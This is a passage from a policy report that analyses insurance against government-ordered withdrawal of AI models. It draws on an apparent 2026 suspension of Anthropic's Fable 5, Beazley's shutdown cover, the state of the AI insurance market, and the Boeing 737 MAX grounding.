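Anthropic warned investors about the episode in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company described the June restrictions, said similar actions could follow, and warned of "significant reputational harm" whatever the final outcome. Anthropic used the phrase "material revenue losses" only about the events of February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon made its designation. Press accounts of the prospectus give no figure for Anthropic's losses from the June suspension.

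Anthropic's sales were running at more than $47 billion a year in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. That is about $2.3 billion over the 18-day suspension, so each 1% of sales that the two models would have contributed is worth roughly $23 million. Their actual share was probably small at first. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in most subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June, so for the first ten days of the suspension it lost income mainly from customers who paid by use. Some of them presumably switched to Opus 4.8 and kept paying Anthropic.

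An insurer would struggle to estimate the lost income more exactly. The usual method is to compare it with earlier sales, but Fable 5 had only three days of them. Later sales are also a poor guide. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that businesses were soon spending more on the cheaper Opus 5, which came out in late July. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers slow by the company's standards. Mowshowitz blames stronger rivals, unpopular Opus models and Fable 5's rules on keeping customer data. Separating the effect of an 18-day suspension from these other causes would be guesswork.

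Anthropic also gave partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by the 20th, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), a trade site that relied partly on users' reports. The company's standard terms describe payments as non-refundable with limited exceptions. If the refunds were voluntary, an insurer could call them a marketing expense. A policy would have to state whether it covers refunds that no contract requires. Otherwise, operators would withhold them from customers with a fair complaint.

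The order also hurt other companies. Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses which had built Fable 5 into their software could face interruptions even if all their staff were American. They could switch to another model, but might first have to repeat their own checks and review their promises to customers. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos, which the EU lost days later. Security teams in allied countries also lost their access.

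Cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models had to stop offering Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the model returned to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services later than to Anthropic's own platforms. Google Cloud lists the model's retirement date as no earlier than June 2027, and customers make plans based on such dates. Withdrawal insurance would cover resellers' and customers' losses only if Anthropic owed them the money under a contract, so both groups would still have reasons to lobby against an order.

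The largest possible loss was a fall in the company's value. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when the order came, and Semafor said the offering added to the pressure on it to settle. FutureSearch estimated that the order cut the chance of the share sale happening before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It also lowered its pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, but barely changed its central estimate. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they suggest that investors mainly feared a long dispute.

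The fear passed, and on 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, above the expected range (Oreskovic, 2026). At that price, the 956 million shares that the company itself sold (Anthropic, 2026) were worth about $79 billion.

Even a 1% fall in a valuation of $1.5 trillion is $15 billion. In the lobbying model from the previous section, an operator with that much at stake and uninsured would spend about $114 million to prevent a withdrawal, and full insurance for $300 million of lost income would reduce that spending by less than $1 million. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand by October, as Mowshowitz notes, so it could easily bear a short suspension without insurance. Withdrawal insurance would have barely changed the motive to resist for a company of this size, though it could matter to a smaller operator with one model and little cash.

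### How a policy would have treated the order

Under a strict reading, withdrawal insurance might have paid nothing, because the Commerce Department only required a licence for foreign nationals and Anthropic itself decided to shut the models down completely. To cover cases like this, the policy would have to define the insured event as any binding restriction that an operator cannot obey without taking the model offline for some or all of its users.

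The policy would also have to name the authorities whose orders count. The proposed scheme covers withdrawals under a treaty, but the Commerce Department acts under national law. A policy that excluded national orders would not cover the June 2026 order, the only real example, but if they were included, the treaty authority, as insurer of last resort, could have to pay for one government's decisions. That government could then restrict models at other countries' expense. One solution is to let national orders trigger the private cover but require the issuing government to pay any public part.

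The motive for an order is a poor test of whether the insurance should pay. An insurer that could refuse claims over political orders would have a reason to call every order political, and neither the insurer nor the operator could prove the motive while the reasons stayed secret. Paying regardless of motive would avoid that dispute, but it would also reduce the harm a vindictive order does to its target, and so perhaps make the order less controversial. The policy could instead require the authority to give its reasons in confidence to an independent examiner, who would confirm only that they concern safety. If the real worry in June was that Chinese companies were copying the model, the examiner would have had to decide whether that counts as a safety concern.

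Informal requests are even harder to insure. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without any published order. If insurance pays only for binding orders, an operator that would have cooperated with an informal request has a reason to insist on a formal order. This could be good, since formal orders are easier to review, but it would slow the response to an urgent risk. If insurance also pays for requests, an operator with a failing product could ask a friendly official for one in order to collect a payout.

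When an order bars only some users, it can be unclear how much of the operator's loss the authority caused. Suppose the hypothetical operator, which earns $50 million a month, gets 40% of its income from foreign nationals. An 18-day shutdown for everyone costs it $30 million, of which only $12 million comes from users the order bars. Paying the full $30 million would remove any reason to build a system for checking nationality, but paying only $12 million would be unfair to an operator that received the order on a Friday evening with immediate effect.

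As a compromise, the insurer could pay for the whole shutdown for a fixed period, say seven days, and then only for the users the order bars. The insured loss would be about $19 million before any deductible. The operator would have a reason to restore service to permitted users quickly, although checking everyone's nationality may lose it customers who object. The same rule would work for the partial release of 26 June, since the insurer would stop paying for each group of customers once the authority let them return.

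The length of the suspension matters just as much. The example policy described earlier has a $30 million deductible, so it would have paid nothing for these 18 days. Insurers can instead set a waiting period, which is a deductible measured in time. With a three-day wait, 10% coinsurance and no other deductible, the same operator would receive $22.5 million for a complete 18-day shutdown, but it would receive nothing if the wait were 30 days.

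But nobody knew on 12 June that the suspension would be short. Six days into it, FutureSearch gave Fable 5 a 50% chance of returning by 22 July, and its range of outcomes extended to 31 January 2027. A suspension until that January date would cost the hypothetical operator about $388 million, of which a policy with a 30-day wait would cover $338 million before coinsurance. A long waiting period therefore still protects the operator against a long suspension, while excluding small claims.

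However, an authority that bears part of the cost of long withdrawals could order a series of 29-day ones, each too short to trigger a payment. The policy would therefore have to add up all the days offline caused by the same fault.

Finally, the policy has to deal with orders that an authority later lifts. The end of the June controls did not settle who had been right. Anthropic had called the order a misunderstanding, while the government attributed its end to joint work on the model. If insurance paid only for mistaken orders, operators would have to prove the regulator wrong to collect, which would encourage the disputes the scheme is meant to prevent. If it paid only for justified orders, operators would have to argue that their own models were dangerous.

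A simpler policy would pay for the days offline, whatever anyone later concluded about the order, unless the operator hid the fault or refused to repair it. If a court found an order unlawful, it could then make the government repay the insurer. This would discourage careless orders, but it might also make officials hesitate when the evidence is incomplete and the danger is real.

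## What private insurers pay when an AI system is shut down

No insurer appears to sell a policy on these terms. The closest product is AI Voluntary Shutdown, which Beazley, a specialist insurer listed in London, added to its cyber policies in September 2026. It covers businesses that switch off their own faulty AI before the fault does serious damage. Like withdrawal insurance, it makes shutting down a faulty system cheaper for the company responsible for doing so.

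### Beazley's shutdown cover

According to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026), Beazley's cover protects organisations that need to suspend a malfunctioning AI system before it causes significant financial and reputational harm. Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) describes the insured loss as business interruption or lost earnings when performance problems force a shutdown. A lender could presumably claim if it turned off its loan-approval system for a week because the system had begun accepting applicants it should have refused. Beazley had confirmed shortly before that its cyber policies cover attacks in which criminals use AI, but Rosanes's *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (2026) notes that this left questions about a client's own AI.

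Neither account of the launch gives the waiting period, limit, exclusions or who decides that a shutdown is necessary, and Beazley does not seem to have published the policy wording. The best available guide is an older Beazley add-on, Voluntary Shutdown Coverage, which concerns hacking. It appears in Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026), a small British sports association's policy that costs £124 a year plus tax.

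Under the older add-on, a client that deliberately shuts down its computers can claim the lost income, but only if the shutdown follows unauthorised access or an infection with malicious code and the insurer has consented first. Cover starts after eight hours, lasts at most 180 days from the interruption and is capped at £250,000, and the client pays the first £1,000. The shutdown must also be necessary to limit a loss that the policy covers. The policy does not cover injury to other people, so on a strict reading a client could not claim for a shutdown meant only to protect them.

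The add-on also covers a shutdown that a government body expressly requires, provided the same kinds of hacking led to it. The client does not need the insurer's consent for this kind of shutdown, so a client that cannot reach its insurer at night is better off if a regulator orders it. A private insurer therefore already pays for some government-ordered shutdowns, although the limit is tiny and only certain kinds of hacking qualify.

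It is unclear whether the new AI cover includes government orders. The announcement does not mention them, and the word "voluntary" suggests that the client must choose to stop. But the older add-on, which also has "voluntary" in its name, does include them.

The developer of a frontier model would probably have more trouble claiming. The new cover addresses risks from AI that businesses use "within their own operations", which is a better description of a bank using a model than of the company selling it. The model would also have to malfunction. In the earlier example of attacks on water plants, the model answers the request competently when it should refuse, so an insurer could argue that it hadn't malfunctioned.

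The older add-on might also cover such a developer, because its definition of unauthorised access includes using a computer system "in an unauthorised manner". If the developer's terms of use forbid help with cyberattacks, it could argue that anyone who gets past its filters is using the system in this way, and that a resulting withdrawal order is therefore covered. The argument would be ambitious, and an insurer that anticipated it would rewrite the clause.

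Even if the argument succeeded, much of the operator's loss would remain uninsured. Business interruption cover in this policy, and in Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* for US clients, excludes loss of market and liability to third parties. That excludes income lost from customers who leave for good, and probably contract penalties. The cover pays lost profit plus costs that continue during the interruption, which is less than lost sales. If $20 million of the hypothetical operator's monthly costs stopped when its model did, its insured loss would be $30 million a month instead of $50 million.

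The sports association's policy also excludes "seizure, nationalisation, confiscation, or destruction of property or data" by official order, and this exclusion overrides every add-on. It would apply to an order to delete a model's weights, and might also apply when an authority takes control of an operator's chips, which the return-of-hardware condition requires before any payment. The proposed scheme would therefore need different wording.

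Businesses that rely on a withdrawn model would probably not be able to claim either. Their policies can cover a supplier's computer failure, but Beazley defines such a failure as an "unintentional and unplanned interruption", and a supplier that obeys a withdrawal order shuts the model down intentionally.

### Why ordinary policies rarely pay for government closures

Most business interruption cover is part of property insurance. It replaces income while a company repairs or rebuilds, so the standard US wording requires "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. A withdrawal order leaves the operator's buildings and chips intact.

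Many property policies also have a civil authority clause, which covers some government closures. In the standard US form, it pays when an authority bars access to the insured premises because of damage to other property within a mile. If police close a street after a warehouse fire, for example, the café next door can claim. Payments start after 72 hours and last for up to four weeks. An order to withdraw an AI model doesn't meet these conditions, because it doesn't bar access to a building and isn't a response to damage nearby. Even if it did, four weeks of cover would replace about $46 million of a $300 million loss.

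Cyber policies dropped the requirement for physical damage and instead require a security breach or system failure, such as a glitch that takes a shop's tills offline. A deliberate shutdown does not qualify, so insurers had to add voluntary shutdown cover. Beazley's *BBR 5.0 enhancements and clarifications* expressly lists it as part of the main business interruption cover.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments closed many businesses without damaging their property, which tested what property policies covered. In *Santo's Italian Café v. Acuity* (2021), a US federal appeals court rejected a claim from an Ohio restaurant that had to stop serving diners indoors. The owner still had the restaurant and could sell takeaway meals, and the judges held that a restriction on using property was not a physical loss of it. Most US courts agreed. They usually rejected civil authority claims too,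 because the orders responded to a virus rather than to damage to nearby property.

A few courts disagreed. In *North State Deli v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2024), North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled for a group of restaurants. Their policies did not define "direct physical loss", so the court resolved the ambiguity against the insurer and accepted that losing the use of a dining room could count. An AI operator could cite this ruling but would have to persuade a court that losing permission to run software is also a physical loss.

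In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, brought a test case against eight insurers on behalf of policyholders. The Supreme Court decided it largely in the policyholders' favour in January 2021. The result differed mainly because of the policy wording. The UK case concerned extensions that paid for closures after a nearby outbreak of disease or restrictions by a public authority, even without physical damage.

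The UK judges also held that a government instruction could count as a restriction even without legal force, if a reasonable person would understand that compliance was compulsory. By that reasoning, a firm government request to limit a model's release might trigger a policy. The judges also allowed a business to claim when it lost the use of only part of its premises or could not carry on part of its trade, which would help an operator that had to shut out only some of its users.

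The court's ruling on causation is the most valuable to an operator. The insurers had argued that the closures caused only part of the loss, because the pandemic would have kept customers at home anyway. The court refused to reduce payments for other effects of the same underlying cause. A withdrawal insurer could similarly argue that customers would have left once they heard about the model's fault. If the news alone would have cut the hypothetical operator's income by 40%, the insurer would offer $180 million instead of $300 million before any deductible. That argument would probably fail under the UK approach.

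Businesses received money for past closures when courts ruled in their favour. But insurers responded to the pandemic by adding exclusions for infectious disease to many policies, and this cover became much harder to buy.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

Insurers are adding exclusions for AI. More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for them in 2026, and CSIS, citing The Information, reports that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. Large insurers including AIG, WR Berkley and Great American sought such exclusions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. In January 2026, an industry body introduced a standard generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Those policies pay for harm to others and never covered the insured's own lost income, so this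 exclusion has little effect on what insurers pay when a model is withdrawn.

DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026) reproduces a much more important clause, apparently from an AI exclusion, that lists any "demand, request, or order" that a company contain or respond to the risks of AI. This describes a withdrawal order almost exactly, and it also includes informal requests. If insurers widely adopted the clause, it would rule out payment even in the limited circumstances where existing policies might pay.

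Most insurers have not taken an explicit position on AI losses, according to Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, which describes a study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. An operator whose policy does not mention such losses might not learn whether it has cover until after it has received a shutdown order and had to decide whether to fight it. A cautious company would therefore assume that it had no cover when making that decision.

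Fenwick finds that cyber insurance remains the most stable source of cover for AI risks, though insurers are tightening that cover too. Life Insurance International reports that QBE would pay only about $250,000 under a $5 million policy when criminals break into a company's language model to use it for free.

A small specialist market for AI cover is growing. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. But CSIS puts the highest specialist limits at $25 million to $50 million per client. Even OpenAI can reportedly buy only about $300 million of cover for its legal exposure.

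These limits are far too low to change how a leading operator responds to a withdrawal. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so $50 million is less than seven hours of revenue. In the earlier model, a $50 million payment to the hypothetical operator with $300 million at stake would lower its lobbying spending only from $36 million to $32 million.

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users, but only if the whole industry coordinates. It finds that the risk is currently becoming harder to insure because agents' abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability.

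### Are withdrawal losses insurable?

Insurers often judge new risks by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. These cover the randomness, frequency and average size of losses, the largest possible loss, unequal information, the premium, the limits of cover, public policy and the law. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, applied them to generative AI in 2025. According to CSIS, AI failed outright on the largest possible loss, loss frequency and unequal information. CSIS also describes other criteria as under strain, but counts five in one passage and six in another.

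That assessment covers generative AI risk in general. Withdrawal losses are easier to insure in one respect, because an operator cannot lose more income than the model would have earned, whereas the damage a dangerous model could do to the public has no obvious limit. An insurer can reduce its maximum payout further by covering no more than 180 days. The biggest companies could still lose enormous sums. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose almost $34 billion in sales if all its models were offline for six months.

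The average loss is fairly easy to measure for an established model, since anyone can check how long it was offline and the operator's accounts show what it earned before. For a new model without a sales record, such as Fable 5, the insurer and operator could agree on a daily payment in advance. This would avoid arguments over sales forecasts but add to moral hazard if the model sold badly.

Withdrawal losses fall furthest short of the insurability criterion of randomness, which includes independence between losses. One authority decides every case, so a new director or a change in policy can raise the risk for all operators at once, even if no model has become more dangerous. A weakness shared across models can do the same. Insurers already face this problem with cloud computing. Under the policy described in Beazley's *Addressing catastrophic cyber risk*, smaller clients get only half their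 normal cover if a major cloud provider is down for more than 72 hours.

The same solution would badly weaken withdrawal insurance. If the insurer halved its $243 million payment whenever a fault affected many models, the operator would bear about $179 million of its loss. It would then spend $25 million on lobbying, compared with less than $3 million under the full policy. Operators would therefore lobby hardest over the faults that endanger the most people.

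Insurers also have too few cases to set a price. Suppose 20 operators buy insurance for ten years. The insurer should expect two withdrawal orders if the yearly risk is 1% and six if it is 3%. If there were four, it would still have little idea which figure was right, although the higher one would justify three times the premium. By then the models and the regulator's methods would also have changed.

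The insurer is at a disadvantage because the operator knows its own test results and can influence whether it is ordered to withdraw the model. A public authority makes the final decision, so the insurer is somewhat better protected than when the client chooses to shut down. Insurers also exclude problems that the client already knew about. The sports association's policy, for example, excludes losses from earlier events if its managers knew of them or could reasonably have foreseen a claim. A similar exclusion for AI could rule out almost every claim, because developers look for weaknesses before release and usually find some. A withdrawal policy would therefore have to cover known faults that the operator had disclosed.

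The premium might be affordable but unattractive. If an insurer charged three times the expected loss to allow for this uncertainty, the hypothetical operator would pay $18 million a year, or 3% of its sales. Over 50 years it would pay $900 million to insure against one expected loss of $300 million. A company with plenty of cash would rather keep the risk, especially when insurers offer such low limits.

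Public policy and the law are smaller obstacles. Many legal systems restrict insurance against fines because it would weaken the punishment. But a safety withdrawal is not a punishment, so insuring the lost income is easier to defend.

### What a legal mandate could create

A law that made withdrawal insurance compulsory would create buyers. It could also keep low-risk operators in the pool and impose a standard policy that pays out when a withdrawal order is issued, without requiring proof of physical damage or a malfunction. Insurers also lack information, so the treaty authority could require operators to share test results and incident reports with them as a condition of their hardware licences. CSIS recommends a national incident database and licensed independent auditors to address the same problem.

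A mandate cannot make withdrawals independent of each other, supply decades of claims data or force investors to provide the capital. If no insurer would sell the required cover, no company could get a licence, and the rule would effectively ban large AI hardware. If only one or two insurers would sell it, they would effectively decide who could run advanced models, based on their own finances. A government that wants either result should legislate for it openly.

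The authority could avoid an accidental ban by requiring only as much cover as the market sells and raising the amount over time. This would be slow, as the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. In the model, lobbying stops when the hypothetical operator's stake falls to $50 million. To reduce the stake that far, a policy would have to pay $250 million, five times the highest specialist limit today.

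Operators could also meet a mandate in form only by insuring themselves through subsidiaries, known as captives. After a withdrawal, money would move from one part of the group to another, but the group would still bear the whole loss and have the same reason to lobby. The law would therefore have to require operators to transfer most of the risk to outsiders.

A pool owned by all the operators would be a better substitute. If 20 members shared a $243 million payment equally, each would owe about $12 million. The operator that lost its model would then have $69 million at stake, including its own share of the payment, and would spend about $6 million on lobbying. But if one fault led to the withdrawal of every member's model, each member would owe the pool as much as it received, so the money would have to come from outside the industry, from reinsurers (which insure insurers) or governments.

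## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Private insurers are wary of AI withdrawals, but they have long insured aircraft makers against a similar event, the grounding of their aircraft. Boeing had $500 million of this cover on 10 March 2019, when a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people. On 12 March Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, telephoned President Trump to defend the aircraft. Boeing thus resisted a grounding even though it was insured. But this is a weak test of withdrawal insurance, because the policy paid for about 3% of the cost of the grounding and none of Boeing's lost sales.

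### What grounding liability insurance covers

Grounding liability insurance covers a company, usually an aircraft or engine maker, against compensation claims from airlines that a safety order has stopped from flying its aircraft. *The evolution of aircraft grounding liability part 1* (2024), by the insurance broker WTW, explains that a mandatory order from an airworthiness authority triggers the cover. Withdrawal insurance has a similar trigger, but grounding liability insurance pays for the airlines' losses, not the manufacturer's own.

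A sample clause in *Grounding Liability Insurance* (2013), by the law firm Jones Day, limits cover to the "loss of use of completed aircraft" that a customer has already accepted. It does not cover finished jets waiting for delivery or orders that customers cancel.

Standard policies also pay only if an accident has injured someone or damaged property before the authority issues its order. A few companies buy "non-occurrence" cover, which drops this requirement, but WTW notes that its limits are typically much lower. An AI regulator hopes to act before anyone is harmed, so only non-occurrence cover would help an operator much.

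Limits are modest by industry standards. The insurer Chubb (2018) offered up to $250 million in a brochure for manufacturers. Boeing's $500 million of cover for groundings was part of a product liability policy with a limit of $2.5 billion, according to slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reported that several insurers shared the risk and passed some of it to reinsurers, and that the policy paid more for each day the planes stayed grounded.

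Insurers have rewritten these policies over the past decade, partly to settle questions that would also arise under a policy for withdrawn AI models. Older wording required a "complete and continuous withdrawal" from flight, which left it unclear whether an order that allowed a few more flights would count. Mondaq's *The evolution of aircraft grounding liability part 1* prints the newer definition in full. It includes orders that allow no more than 48 hours, five flights or ten flying hours before the aircraft must stop. Policies can also cover partial groundings, such as a ban on long flights over water. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was also partial, since it barred only foreign nationals.

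The newer wording also limits payment to groundings ordered by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its European counterpart EASA, or the authority that first certified the aircraft or its engines. Insurers wanted to avoid paying for a "political grounding". Under this wording, China's ban on the MAX would not have triggered payment on its own, but EASA's order a day later probably would have.

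A manufacturer that grounds its aircraft voluntarily may get nothing from its insurance, which gives it a reason to wait for an order. The newer wording partly corrects this by allowing cover to start when the manufacturer tells airlines to stop flying, provided a recognised authority then orders exactly the same thing. A withdrawal policy could copy this rule, so that an operator that switched off a dangerous model on Friday would not lose three days' cover if the regulator issued its order on Monday.

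### Boeing and the FAA before the grounding

The FAA had reason to ground the MAX months before the second crash. After the first crash, it suspected MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor failed. In late 2018 the FAA predicted 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed the software, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second crash, bringing the fleet to 387.

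In January 2019 Boeing told the FAA that adding MCAS did not affect flight safety or the skills pilots needed. It proposed the lowest level of training, which consisted of written material. The FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that the software change might not qualify for that level of training.

If the FAA had grounded the fleet that winter, Boeing could probably have claimed on its insurance, since an accident had already happened. The insurance evidently did not persuade Boeing to seek a grounding, but there is little sign that Boeing lobbied against one either. A Boeing vice-president arranged a call about the first crash with Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety. Bahrami later told investigators that he recalled no conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the crashes.

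After the Ethiopian crash, other countries acted before the United States. China banned the aircraft on 11 March, and EASA, Britain, Australia and Singapore, among others, followed on 12 March. The FAA issued a notice on 11 March that allowed the MAX to keep flying, and on the evening of 12 March it said that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

*U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* (Shepardson, 2023) reports an inspector general's finding that individual FAA engineers recommended a grounding, but officials at headquarters and in Seattle decided against it. In a draft analysis, one engineer estimated the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline. An official took the analysis to imply a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. At a constant rate, each two days of delay would carry about a 1% risk of an accident.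 The engineer lacked the detailed flight data needed to complete the analysis, and managers did not review it.

*Boeing CEO Said to Assure Trump of 737 Safety in Call* (Sink and Johnsson, 2019) reports that Muilenburg called Trump on the 12th, shortly after the president had complained that modern aircraft were too complicated. Press reports describe him vouching for the aircraft's safety but do not quote an explicit request to keep it in service. Still, regulators abroad were rapidly grounding the MAX, so that was almost certainly his purpose. AFP's *One year after Lion Air crash Boeing 737 MAX jets remains grounded* (2019) reports that he ended the call believing he had the president's backing.

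On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami flight data from the two crashes side by side. It also showed him physical evidence from the Ethiopian site that the wing flaps had been retracted, the position in which MCAS can activate. Bahrami told the House committee that he went straight to the FAA's acting head and said, "we need to ground the fleet". Trump announced the grounding that day, and the FAA issued its order at 3 pm.

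The call probably did little to delay the decision. The FAA had already refused to act on the 11th, the day before Muilenburg phoned. It said it was waiting for better data, and the inspector general's review of its emails supported this explanation, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The House committee was harsher and blamed "regulatory capture", meaning the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. That could explain the FAA's caution over the winter and during those three days, even without a phone call. GBH's *Airplane grounding tests Boeing's influence in Washington* (2019) similarly describes Boeing's long-standing direct access to the top of government.

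### How much of the loss was insured

Boeing's insurers paid quickly. *Boeing recovered $500mn from insurers due to fleet suspension* (Sheehan, 2019) reports that the company had recovered its full $500 million by the end of June 2019. Boeing still recorded a $5.6 billion charge, net of insurance, for compensating airlines, so insurance had by then covered about 8% of the expected compensation.

The estimate then grew because the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The table's cost estimates for 2019 and 2020 come from Aviation Week's *BOEING*, with the insurance money added back to show the full cost of compensation.

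| Cost of the grounding, as estimated in January 2020 | $ billion | Paid by grounding insurance ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| Higher cost of building 737s | 6.3 | 0 |
| Halting production and restarting it slowly | 4.0 | 0 |
| Total | 19.1 | 0.5 |

The insurance covered 5.7% of the compensation and 2.6% of the total. The total before adding back the insurance money matches the $18.6 billion in FreightWaves' *MAX grounding pushes Boeing to $1 billion fourth-quarter loss*. Shepardson later put the cost to Boeing at more than $20 billion, which would make the insured share less than 2.5%. None of these totals fully counts the sales Boeing lost to Airbus.

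The uninsured costs arose largely because Boeing kept building an aircraft it could not deliver. By January 2020 it had about 400 finished jets parked in Washington state and Texas, CBS News reported, and it could not collect most of the price until customers received them. An AI operator would have idle chips and data centres to pay for, but no growing stock of undelivered products.

The example withdrawal policy described earlier pays 81% of a $300 million loss. To cover the same share of Boeing's loss, insurers would have had to provide about $15.5 billion, 31 times the actual limit.

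### Compensation and insurance after 2019

Airlines waited longer than Boeing to be paid. By the end of 2020, Boeing had paid them about $3.4 billion and still owed an estimated $5.5 billion. It expected to settle $2.3 billion of the remainder by charging them less for future deliveries. Airlines had to keep buying from Boeing to receive these discounts, so the arrangement also protected Boeing's order book.

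In January 2021 Boeing settled a US Department of Justice charge that two of its former pilots had conspired to defraud the FAA during the agency's evaluation of the MAX. The settlement included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead and a penalty of $243.6 million. Boeing had already paid part of the airline compensation and had already counted all of it in its estimates.

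The insurers had paid about 18 months before this settlement. A withdrawal policy that does not cover operators who hide faults would have the same timing problem. If the insurer waits until investigators have finished, the operator may not trust the policy enough to comply. If the insurer pays at once, it needs a right to reclaim the money later.

The claim shocked a small market. The broker Willis Re warned in 2019 that it could become the largest the aviation market had ever paid outside war, and could consume three to four years of the premiums that aerospace reinsurers collect for covering large losses. Boeing's limit later fell to $250 million per occurrence, according to Insurance Insider's *Boeing grounding limits cut to $250mn before latest 737 Max debacle*. Insurers had halved it in response to a grounding that cost nearly 40 times the original limit.

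Grounding liability insurance remained available after the 737 MAX was grounded. Global Aerospace's *Extensive Grounding Liability Insurance Experience* advertises policies for groundings with or without an accident and for partial groundings. The price of this cover is harder to establish because published figures are for aerospace insurance as a whole. *Aerospace Insurance Market Renewal Outlook* (Dubec and Lewis, 2025) reports that those premiums were broadly unchanged in 2024, even though the value at risk had risen. Insurers still had plenty of capacity but were examining clients more closely. This gives some hope that a market for withdrawal insurance could survive a large claim, though probably with lower limits just when operators had learned how much cover they needed.

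### Would more insurance have changed Boeing's response?

The simplest explanation for Boeing's resistance is that the cover was too small to matter. A company facing a $19 billion loss has almost the same reason to fight whether or not an insurer pays the first $500 million. In the earlier lobbying model, cover of this size would reduce spending by less than 1%. Grounding liability insurance also does not cover production costs, so even unlimited cover would have left Boeing with $10.3 billion of the loss, more than half of the total.

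The insurance became even less effective over time, because Boeing bore the full cost of every further day once the insurers had paid their limit. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, during the work to return the MAX to service. By then the policy had apparently paid out in full, so it gave Boeing no incentive to wait. An AI withdrawal policy with a low limit would have the same weakness in a long suspension.

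The alternative is that Boeing would have resisted the grounding at any level of cover, because its reputation and order book were worth more than any policy could pay. The MAX was its best-selling aircraft. Cancellations exceeded new orders by 136 in 2019 and by 529 in 2020, although the pandemic caused some of the 2020 cancellations. This uninsured stake in reputation and orders is probably larger for a company with one dominant product. Legal exposure adds to it, because accepting that the aircraft was unsafe could have strengthened the case of the victims' families, whose claims analysts expected to exceed $1 billion.

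But concern for reputation does not always lead a company to resist. A third crash would have done far more damage than an early grounding. In Risk & Insurance's *Aviation Insurance Expert Weighs In on the Grounding of Boeing 737 MAX*, the broker Brad Meinhardt cites the same orders and worried customers as reasons for Boeing to work with regulators and fix the fault quickly. On 13 March, Boeing brought the FAA the evidence that led to the grounding. Muilenburg may have believed that the aircraft was safe, as the FAA was saying in public on the day he called. An insurer that tests the product might correct an honest mistake about risk, but insurance alone can't.

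The two explanations also overlap. In the lobbying model, a phone call is worth making to protect almost any sum, and a policy that paid 90% of the $19.1 billion would still have left Boeing with $1.9 billion to lose. Very large cover might therefore have reduced only slower and more expensive forms of resistance, such as lawsuits or advertising.

Governments also have their own reasons to protect a large manufacturer. *Trump Wants to Know if Boeing's Okay* (Johnsson and Park, 2019) reports that Trump telephoned Muilenburg in December 2019 to ask about the company's health, the day before Boeing announced it would suspend production of the MAX. Muilenburg assured him that there would be no layoffs. Withdrawal insurance would not ease a president's worries about jobs or exports, so a regulator could come under pressure even if the operator applied none.

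In a later grounding, the FAA acted faster even though Boeing seems to have had less insurance. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 of the aircraft "within hours". Boeing seems to have had only $250 million of cover by then. This rough comparison is weak evidence about Boeing's motives, because the fault was visible, the suspension lasted about three weeks and the FAA had been heavily criticised for its delay in 2019. It suggests, however, that the regulator's readiness to act can matter more than the manufacturer's insurance.

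The 2024 case also shows that a fixed limit covers a larger share of the cost when a suspension is short. Boeing recorded $443 million in compensation to MAX customers that year, net of insurance, according to its *Segment and Revenue Information*. If its insurers paid the full $250 million, they covered 36% of the total compensation, compared with less than 6% after the 2019 grounding.

Boeing's chief executive called the president even though Boeing had a small liability policy. The record cannot show what he would have done if Boeing had had $15 billion of cover for its own losses, because no manufacturer has ever had such a policy. Evidence of what Boeing's executives thought about their insurance in March 2019 would help, but the House committee's account of the days before the grounding is about flight data and does not mention insurance.

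## Compensation for livestock slaughtered to stop disease

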